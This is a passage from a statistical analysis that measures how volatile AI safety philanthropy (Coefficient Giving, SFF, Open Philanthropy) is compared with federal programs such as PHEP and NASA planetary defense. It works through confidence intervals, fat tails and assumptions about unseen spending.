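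A comparison of two programs carries the uncertainty of both volatility figures. The usual method is an F-test on the ratio of the two variances. With ten growth rates per program, one standard deviation has to be about twice the other to reject equal volatility at the 95% level. With three per program, it has to be more than six times the other. Suppose AI safety funding has three growth rates, a federal program has ten, and the AI safety standard deviation is three times the federal one. The 95% interval for the true ratio of standard deviations then runs from about 1.3 to 19. Such data would support the claim that AI safety funding is more volatile, but the size of the difference would remain very uncertain.

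Pooling several funders can narrow the interval. If three funders each have three growth rates and similar underlying volatility, the compiler can average their variances and take the square root. As long as the funders' growth rates vary independently, the interval shrinks from 0.52–6.29 to 0.64–2.20 times the estimate. The result describes a typical funder, though, and the field's total may be steadier. Bulíř and Hamann (2007) similarly relied on a large number of countries to conclude that aid volatility had worsened somewhat in 2000–03, which four years of aid to one country could hardly have shown.

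### Why budgets break the normal assumption

Public budgets tend to change little in most years and a great deal in a few. *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets*, by Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, found this pattern in several countries. The yearly changes have a fat-tailed distribution, with more values near zero and more very large ones than a bell curve would have. *How Robust are Distributional Findings of Punctuated Equilibrium in Public Budgets?*, by Epp and Baumgartner, checked whether the pattern in US federal budgets was an artifact of the data, and found that removing the possible causes it examined made only a small difference.

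The changes may not be independent either. *Noah and Joseph Effects in Government Budgets* (Jones and Breunig, 2007) describes two features of US budgets. The Noah effect, named after the biblical flood, is a sudden change far larger than a bell curve would predict. The Joseph effect, named after Egypt's seven fat and seven lean years, is a long run of good or bad years without a regular cycle. If a ten-year record falls entirely within one run, it contains less information than ten independent draws would.

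Fat tails make a standard deviation depend heavily on a few years. A program whose funding stays flat for nine years and doubles in the tenth has a volatility of 0.22. So does one whose funding alternates between rising 23% and falling 19% for the whole decade. Leaving out the doubling reduces the first program's volatility to zero, but leaving out any single year hardly changes the second's. A compiler can show how much a figure depends on one year by recalculating the volatility with each growth rate left out in turn.

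The chi-square interval is unreliable for such non-normal data. The central limit theorem often helps with averages, because the average of many values is close to normal even if the values themselves aren't. The University of Saskatchewan's *Chi squared test for variance or standard deviation* explains that the theorem doesn't help the chi-square test for a variance in this way. Minitab's *1-Sample Standard Deviation Test*, a white paper from a statistics software company, says that when the data aren't normal, the method becomes less accurate as the sample grows.

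Minitab uses an alternative that Bonett published in 2006, which widens the interval when the sample has heavy tails. In Minitab's simulations, the method needed about 20 observations for data with normal or light tails, 80 for moderately heavy tails and 200 for heavy ones. Even the federal budget dataset that begins in fiscal 1947 has fewer than 80 yearly growth rates per program.

Bonett's formula can still roughly show how much too narrow the usual interval is. It uses excess kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are and is zero for a bell curve. With ten growth rates and an excess kurtosis of 3, Bonett's interval runs from about 0.44 to 2.84 times the estimate, compared with 0.69 to 1.83 for the usual one. Ten observations are too few for Bonett's limits to be reliable, but they suggest treating the usual interval as a minimum width.

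Researchers also disagree about how to measure the tails. Some favor the traditional measure, L-kurtosis, while others prefer t-scores, Gini coefficients or fitted Pareto curves (Workman and Thomas, 2024). With ten yearly changes, none of these is likely to be precise enough to support a conclusion, so listing the largest changes and their causes seems more useful.

### Spending that nobody can see

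Every AI safety series leaves out some money, such as company research or private gifts. The effect on volatility depends on how large the hidden part is, how much it swings, and whether it moves with the visible part. If w is the visible share of all spending, then

total growth = w × visible growth + (1 − w) × hidden growth

This is exact for symmetric growth rates if w is the visible share of the two-year average, and approximately right for log growth rates when the changes are small. The variance of a sum is the variance of each term plus twice their covariance. If w stays about the same from year to year, this gives

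total variance = w²σv² + (1 − w)²σh² + 2w(1 − w)ρσvσh

Here σv and σh are the volatilities of visible and hidden spending. The correlation ρ between the two kinds of spending is 1 if they always move together, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they always move in opposite directions.

Suppose the visible half of the money has a volatility of 0.4 and the hidden half has a volatility of 0.2. The first two terms are 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.04 and 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01. The third is 0.04 × ρ.

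| Correlation | Total variance | Total volatility |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

In all three cases the total's volatility is below the 0.4 that an outsider would measure, but it can also be higher. If the hidden half had a volatility of 0.8 and no correlation with the visible half, the total's volatility would be 0.45.

The correlation between visible and hidden funding could plausibly be positive or negative. Donors' shared exposure to technology stocks would tend to make it positive. It is negative when some donors step in after others leave, or when a donor changes channels, for example when someone who used to give privately starts giving through a fund that publishes its grants. In that case, visible funding rises and hidden funding falls by the same amount, although recipients get no more money.

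Hidden money can distort the figure less when the visible share is high. If 90% of the money is visible, and the visible and hidden parts again have volatilities of 0.4 and 0.2, the total's volatility must lie between 0.34 and 0.38, whatever the correlation. If the hidden part is instead twice as volatile as the visible part, the range is still only 0.28 to 0.44. With a visible share of 50%, that same assumption gives a range of 0.20 to 0.60.

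Research on US employers shows that including units missing from published data can reverse a trend. Earlier studies covered publicly traded firms, which publish accounts, and found that the average firm's volatility had roughly doubled since the early 1960s. Davis and colleagues used government records that also include privately held firms, which provide more than two-thirds of private-sector jobs, and found that average volatility across all firms fell by more than 40% between 1981 and 1996. Published grant lists may be just as unrepresentative of AI safety funding.

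### A recommended procedure

1. Choose one definition of AI safety funding and keep it for every year. Pair the series with a federal one at the same level and stage, such as one funder's commitments with one program's obligations, and treat multi-year awards the same way in both.

2. Use the same years for both series, ideally at least eleven, which give ten growth rates. Leave out the latest year if its records are incomplete, and adjust both series with the same price index.

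3. Mark every change of source or method and leave the growth rate across it blank. If either series contains an exceptional sum, prepare a second version of both without such sums.

4. Calculate log growth rates. If either series contains a real zero, use symmetric growth rates for both.

5. Calculate the standard deviation of each set of growth rates, dividing by n − 1. Report it as the main result, together with n and the average growth rate.

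6. Report each series' largest drop from a peak. Where a series has no breaks, calculate its detrended volatility as a check on the main result.

7. Repeat step 5 with each growth rate left out in turn, and report the lowest and highest results. If one year accounts for most of the volatility, name it and explain what happened.

8. Divide the AI safety figure by the federal one and calculate a 95% interval for the ratio with the F distribution. State that fat tails probably make the true interval wider.

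9. If the programs differ in size by more than a factor of two, repeat the comparison with size adjustments of β = 1/6 and β = 1/4. Keep the unadjusted ratio in the report.

10. Estimate the visible share of AI safety funding and a plausible range for the volatility of the rest. Apply the unseen-spending formula with correlations of −1, 0 and 1, and divide each result by the federal figure. If these ratios fall on both sides of one, the records can't show which source of funding is more volatile overall, and the conclusion should cover visible funding only.

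## The calculation with real budgets

Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) each have consecutive yearly totals from a single source, so the calculation can start with them. Coefficient Giving committed $168m in 2024 and $351m in 2025, and plans over $1bn for 2026. According to Manifund, SFF's own chart shows $33m for 2023, $41m for 2024, $35m for 2025 and $64m for 2026.

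### Coefficient and SFF

Coefficient's log growth rates are ln(351 ÷ 168) = 0.737 and ln(1,000 ÷ 351) = 1.047. Their average is 0.892, and each differs from it by 0.155. The squared differences add up to 0.048. With two growth rates, n − 1 is 1, so the volatility is the square root of 0.048, or 0.22.

SFF's growth rates are 0.217, −0.158 and 0.604, with an average of 0.221. The squared distances from that average add up to 0.290. Half of that is 0.145, and its square root is 0.38.

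| Measure | Coefficient, 2024–26 | SFF, 2023–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of variation | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| Standard deviation of log growth rates | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Average growth per year | 144% | 25% |

Coefficient's funding is far more volatile than SFF's by the coefficient of variation, but SFF's is more volatile by the recommended measure, the standard deviation of growth rates. Coefficient's largest total is six times its smallest, which makes its coefficient of variation high, but its funding more than doubled in both years, so its growth was fairly even. SFF's totals are closer together, but they rose, fell and then rose by 83%, so its growth rates varied more.

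That ranking has almost no statistical support. The 95% interval for Coefficient's volatility is wide, from 0.10 to 7.0, because the estimate rests on only two growth rates. SFF's interval runs from 0.20 to 2.4. The interval for the ratio of SFF's volatility to Coefficient's is 0.06 to 11, so either funder's underlying volatility could be more than ten times the other's.

Coefficient's volatility figure also depends on its planned commitments for 2026. If it commits $733m, its growth rate will be the same as in 2025 and its volatility will be zero. If it commits $1.5bn, its volatility will be 0.51. Strictly, the procedure excludes unfinished years, and without 2026 there would be only one growth rate, which is too few to calculate volatility.

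SFF's 2026 total is more certain, but much of the increase came from the $29m that Dustin Moskovitz added to the main round. Without that money, the series is $33m, $41m, $35m and $35m, and the volatility falls from 0.38 to 0.19. The higher figure measures how much the money available to SFF's applicants varied, and the lower one is closer to how steadily Jaan Tallinn has given.

SFF's totals fell only once, in 2025, but its AI funding may have risen that year. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts AI's share at 86%, which gives $30m for 2025. The 2024 figure is about $27m if the main round's 66% AI share applies to all of that year's funding, or $34m if all the money outside the main round was for AI. SFF's AI funding therefore rose by 11% in 2025 under the first assumption, or fell by 12% under the second.

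### The OpenAI grant of 2017

A single award can dominate a short series. Open Philanthropy's funding for technical AI safety rose from $6.56m in 2016 to $43.2m in 2017, and $30m of the 2017 figure was one grant to OpenAI. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) lists the grant as $10m a year for three years, awarded in March 2017.

Spreading the grant moves $20m out of 2017 and lowers that year's total to $23.2m. But spreading only the most conspicuous grant would be inconsistent. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) describes another three-year award from the same year, worth $3.75m. The 2016 total has the same problem, because most of it seems to be a two-year, $5.6m award to the academic centre CHAI.

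| Treatment | 2016 | 2017 | Log growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All grants counted at award | $6.56m | $43.2m | 1.88 |
| OpenAI grant removed | $6.56m | $13.2m | 0.70 |
| OpenAI grant spread | $6.56m | $23.2m | 1.26 |
| OpenAI and MIRI grants spread | $6.56m | $20.7m | 1.15 |
| OpenAI, MIRI and CHAI grants spread | $3.76m | $23.5m | 1.83 |

Spreading only the OpenAI grant seems to remove a third of the growth. Spreading the CHAI grant as well restores nearly all of it, because the 2016 total also falls. The last row is incomplete, since some of the other grants probably covered several years, but it shows that correcting only one outlier in a series can be misleading.

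Removing the grant altogether is also defensible. Open Philanthropy expected the main benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI, which included a board seat, rather than from the money. It also noted that most of OpenAI's work at the time was on advancing AI research in general. Someone compiling a total of money spent only on safety work could reasonably leave out most of the $30m.

Counting the whole OpenAI grant in 2017 raises that year's growth but at first lowers the volatility. Open Philanthropy's 2015 total was $1.19m, so the log growth rate for 2016 was 1.71. With the whole grant counted, the rate for 2017 is similar, so growth varies less between the two years. The table below gives the volatility for 2015 to 2017, then adds a hypothetical 2018 in which Open Philanthropy awards another $13.2m.

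| Treatment of the OpenAI grant | Volatility, 2015–17 | With the invented 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Counted at award | 0.13 | 1.72 |
| Spread over three years | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| Removed | 0.71 | 0.86 |

With three years of data, counting the whole $30m in 2017 makes funding look the steadiest. Adding the next year makes this treatment by far the most volatile, because the total then drops by 69%. A series that ends just after a large award tends to include the rise in funding but miss the fall. This matters for any series that ends in 2026, when Coefficient approved several of its largest grants ever.

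### The longest AI safety records

No published field-wide series is both long and consistent. The chart in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* covers the most years, but the last two years aren't comparable with each other. Trace goes back to 2003, but it also includes many animal welfare grants, which came with the Coefficient and EA Funds data, according to *Announcing Trace*. Removing those grants would require using Trace's cause labels, which are uncertain, and yearly changes in the remaining total would partly reflect which funders publish their grants. This section therefore compares named funders with federal programs, not the whole field with Congress.

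The longest unbroken record for one funder covers seven years. *Open Philanthropy’s AI grants* analyses 107 awards and fits a straight line to the yearly totals for 2015 to 2021, in 2020 dollars. The line rises by $9.34m a year, with a standard error of $4.88m. The p-value is 0.11, so if there were no underlying trend, a slope at least this steep would occur about one time in nine.

Those statistics are enough to recover the size of the swings:

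- **Distance from the trend.** For seven consecutive years, the standard error of the slope equals the typical distance from the line divided by √28. The typical distance is therefore 4.88 × 5.29, or $25.8m.
- **Average year.** The analysis extends the line to $105m in 2025, which is $96.3m after removing its assumed inflation of 1.75% a year. Going back seven years at $9.34m a year gives $30.9m for 2018, the middle of the period.
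- **Relative volatility.** Dividing $25.8m by $30.9m gives 0.84.

The coefficient of variation, calculated from the same statistics, is about 1.0. Two large awards probably account for much of this variation. The OpenAI grant and $55m over five years for CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, make up about two-fifths of everything Open Philanthropy awarded in the seven years. How much spreading grants over their terms would lower the figure cannot be calculated without the yearly amounts.

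A regression on only seven years of data also establishes little. The 95% interval for the slope runs from a fall of $3m a year to a rise of $22m. The line predicts $105m for 2025, less than a third of the $324m that Coefficient's main AI fund lists for that year, although the categories may not match exactly.

SFF's round announcements give a second record, with totals of $5.45m in 2020, $19.4m in 2021, $18.1m in 2022, $42.3m in 2023, $24.0m in 2024 and $34.9m in 2025. The volatility of this series is 0.73, with an interval of 0.44 to 2.1. That is almost twice the figure from SFF's own chart, and the extra years explain only part of the difference. The chart shows funding rising in 2024 and falling in 2025, while the round totals show the reverse. Over the three years that both records cover, volatility is 0.27 in the chart and 0.67 in the round totals.

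The chart is probably the better guide to yearly giving, since it includes SFF's side programs and a round can pay out in the year after the one in its name, but the rounds give a longer series.

The FTX Future Fund gave about $32m in 2022 and nothing before or after. Adding that to SFF's $18.1m for 2022 raises the volatility of this series only from 0.73 to 0.76. If FTX gave $18.7m, as in the lower tally, the volatility falls to 0.67. SFF's total more than doubled in 2023, which replaced much of the lost FTX money. But the money did not necessarily go to the same recipients, so an organisation that relied on FTX could lose all its funding in a year when the total hardly changed.

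FTX's effect on the largest drop is clearer. Funding from SFF's rounds fell 43% from its 2023 peak to 2024. Adding $32m from FTX moves the peak to 2022 and increases the drop to 52%.

Grants recorded late can distort measured volatility even more than a fund's collapse. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* lists Open Philanthropy's technical grants, excluding those for testing what AI systems can do, at $62.1m in 2022, $43.4m in 2023 and a projected $10.8m in 2024. These figures have a volatility of 0.73. Replacing the projection with the $21m to $25m implied by the funder's later full-year total lowers the volatility to between 0.14 and 0.26, so most of the original figure was due to grants that hadn't yet been added to the database.

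### The federal programs

NASA's planetary defense program has the best federal record of the three chosen for comparison. Its budget grew from $3.3m in 2008 to $157m in 2019, and the record has no missing years, which gives eleven growth rates. They average 0.351, or 42% a year, with a standard deviation of 0.32. Removing 2012, when the budget rose by 162%, lowers the standard deviation to 0.26. Removing any other year leaves it between 0.29 and 0.33.

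In the recent years that match SFF's, planetary defense received $135.5m in 2023, $296.7m in 2024 and about $338m in 2026. The 2025 budget is missing, but these figures are enough to set a minimum for the volatility. The log growth rate for 2024 was 0.784, and the rates for 2025 and 2026 must add up to 0.130 whatever the 2025 budget was. The standard deviation of the three rates is smallest, at 0.41, if the last two are equal at 0.065 each. If the stopgap law kept the 2025 budget flat, the standard deviation is 0.42.

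PHEP, the grants to state and local health departments, received $715m in 2022 and $735m in each of the next four years. Its growth rates are 0.028, 0, 0 and 0, with a standard deviation of 0.014. Over the four years that match SFF's, the standard deviation is zero. If inflation varied by about a percentage point from year to year, that alone would give PHEP's real budget a volatility of about 0.01.

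The calculation excludes Cooperative Threat Reduction unless its exact yearly budgets are available, because using a rounded $350m for every year would make its volatility zero.

| Series | Growth rates | Volatility | 95% interval | Coefficient of variation | Detrended volatility | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient, 2024–26 | 2 | 0.22 | 0.10–7.0 | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0% |
| SFF chart, 2023–26 | 3 | 0.38 | 0.20–2.4 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 15% |
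| SFF rounds, 2020–25 | 5 | 0.73 | 0.44–2.1 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 43% |
| PHEP, 2022–26 | 4 | 0.014 | 0.008–0.05 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0% |
| Planetary defense, 2023–26 | 3 | 0.42 (assumes flat 2025) | 0.22–2.6 | – | – | – |
| Planetary defense, 2008–19 | 11 | 0.32 | 0.22–0.56 | 1.08 | 0.25 | 1% |

"Volatility" in the table is the standard deviation of log growth rates. The intervals assume that these rates are normally distributed, and PHEP's interval is the least reliable because three of its four growth rates are identical.

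Both AI funders are far more volatile than PHEP. Coefficient's figure is 16 times PHEP's, with an interval for the ratio of about 4 to 470, and SFF's is 28 times PHEP's, with an interval of about 7 to 170. Even allowing for fat tails, PHEP's regular budget is unlikely to have been less steady than either funder's giving over these years.

The comparison with planetary defense depends on which records are used. In matching years, planetary defense has a volatility of about 0.42, slightly above SFF's 0.38 and almost twice Coefficient's 0.22. In the older records, SFF's rounds are 2.3 times as volatile as planetary defense, and the interval for that ratio, 1.1 to 6.8, just excludes equality. But leaving out SFF's growth in either 2021 or 2024 brings equality back into the interval. The older NASA series also ends in 2019, before SFF's begins in 2020.

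From 2013 to 2019, planetary defense budgets typically differed from a fitted straight line by 39% of the average budget. The same calculation for Open Philanthropy's seven-year record gives 84%, about twice as much. With only seven years in each series, the interval for the ratio runs from 0.8 to 5.7. Part of the gap comes from comparing Open Philanthropy's multi-year awards, counted in full, with a budget that Congress mostly supplied one year at a time.

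Someone worried about layoffs can learn more from the largest drops. Neither federal program shows a serious cut within its unbroken record. Some smaller AI funders made severe cuts. According to Manifund, the Long-Term Future Fund gave $5m to $6m a year through 2024 and $1.2m in 2025, a fall of around 80%. Coefficient's growth more than made up for this in the field's total, but not necessarily for the individuals and small projects the fund supported.

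### Spreading and size

Coefficient's recent awards can be spread over their terms only where those terms are public, as they are for BlueDot Impact, Redwood Research and Epoch AI. Another 2026 award gives $50m over two years to Kairos, which trains people for the field. Spreading these four awards evenly lowers Coefficient's total to $334m for 2025 and $903m for 2026 but leaves the volatility at 0.22.

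The $160m for Resolution could matter more, but Coefficient Giving doesn't say how many years it covers. If it covers four, the 2026 total falls to $783m and the volatility to 0.12. Spreading every grant over its term might then raise or lower the volatility, since the 2024 total would lose some money to later years and gain some from awards made before 2024.

Adjusting for size makes little difference for Coefficient, because its median total of $351m is close to planetary defense's recent budget. But SFF's median is $38m, and rescaling its volatility of 0.38 to a $297m program gives 0.27 with an exponent of 1/6 and 0.23 with an exponent of 1/4. After this adjustment, SFF looks clearly steadier than planetary defense. Rescaled to PHEP's $735m, SFF's volatility is between 0.18 and 0.23, still more than ten times PHEP's.

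The older pair needs no adjustment. SFF's rounds had a median of $22m and planetary defense had one of $30m.

### Emergency money and windfalls

The federal series in the table contain only regular budgets, so supplemental appropriations don't affect those figures. To illustrate the effect of including them, suppose PHEP's regular budget was $680m in 2019 and 2020 and $700m in 2021, followed by the recorded $715m and $735m. Its volatility over those five years would be 0.013. Adding the $2.45bn that two March 2020 laws reserved for similar grants to the 2020 budget would raise it to 1.2.

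On the AI side, adding the $665m donation that the Future of Life Institute received in 2021 to SFF's rounds raises their volatility from 0.73 to 3.0. The AI series is more volatile than PHEP whether both windfalls are included or both are left out. It is less volatile only if the pandemic money is included and the donation is not. The years don't match exactly, and the large figures mainly reflect these two events, so they aren't good estimates of how much funding from either source usually varies.

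The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) may soon add a smaller one-off payment, an advertised prize of $5m to $20m for arranging inspections between leading AI companies. If someone wins it, the payment could equal 8% to 31% of the fund's 2026 total, so a compiler should show the result both with and without it.

### Company spending and hidden donations

The final test adds money that the two funders' totals don't include. Coefficient and SFF together gave $209m in 2024 and $386m in 2025. Their 2026 total is $1,035m, assuming Coefficient's plan includes the $29m that Moskovitz gave through SFF. The combined volatility is 0.26, or 0.28 if the $29m is separate.

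Two assumptions about the unseen amount cover a wide range:

- **Low:** $137m in 2025, made up of the $105m that Manifund lists for Longview, Macroscopic and AISTOF, plus McAleese's old estimate of $32m for company safety teams. The visible share is then 74%.
- **High:** $705m in 2025, made up of the same $105m and $600m for companies. The company figure is in the range that Anthropic's compute data suggested for that company alone in 2026. The visible share is then 35%.

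Nobody has measured how volatile the unseen part is, so the table tries a steady 0.1 and a very unstable 0.8.

| Visible share | Volatility of unseen money | Correlation −1 | Correlation 0 | Correlation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74% | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 74% | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| 35% | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| 35% | 0.8 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

The two lowest results hold only if unseen money falls whenever visible money grows faster than usual, by amounts that almost exactly cancel. There is no sign of that in 2026. Manifund's forecasts for Longview, Macroscopic and AISTOF total up to $340m, more than three times the 2025 figure, while Coefficient and SFF also grow rapidly. Partly speculative forecasts for one year can't establish a correlation, but they make the first column look unlikely.

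### Results across the versions

The next table compares the main versions with PHEP's 0.014 and planetary defense's recent 0.42. For the SFF rounds, it uses planetary defense's older figure of 0.32 instead.

| Version | AI safety volatility | Above PHEP? | Above planetary defense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient, as reported | 0.22 | Yes | No |
| Coefficient, known multi-year grants spread | 0.12–0.22 | Yes | No |
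| Coefficient, 2026 total between $733m and $1.5bn | 0–0.51 | Yes, unless the total is below about $748m | Only above about $1.3bn |
| SFF chart, as reported | 0.38 | Yes | No |
| SFF chart without Moskovitz | 0.19 | Yes | No |
| SFF chart, adjusted for size | 0.18–0.27 | Yes | No |
| SFF rounds, leaving out one growth rate at a time | 0.58–0.84 | Yes | Yes |
| Both funders with unseen money | 0.01–0.61 | In 11 of 12 cases | In 3 of 12 cases |

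AI safety philanthropy is more volatile than PHEP in every version of the calculation except the few in which growth rates happen to match or funding missing from the data cancels out the swings. This finding also depends on treating exceptional sums the same way in both series.

No such finding holds for planetary defense, because the result depends on the years compared, on whether SFF's chart or its rounds are used, and on assumptions about company spending. Even in the closest match, 0.38 for SFF against 0.42 for planetary defense, the interval for the ratio runs from 0.15 to 5.7. The two federal programs differ from each other in volatility more than planetary defense differs from any AI funder, so whether an AI funder is more volatile than a federal program depends on which program is used.
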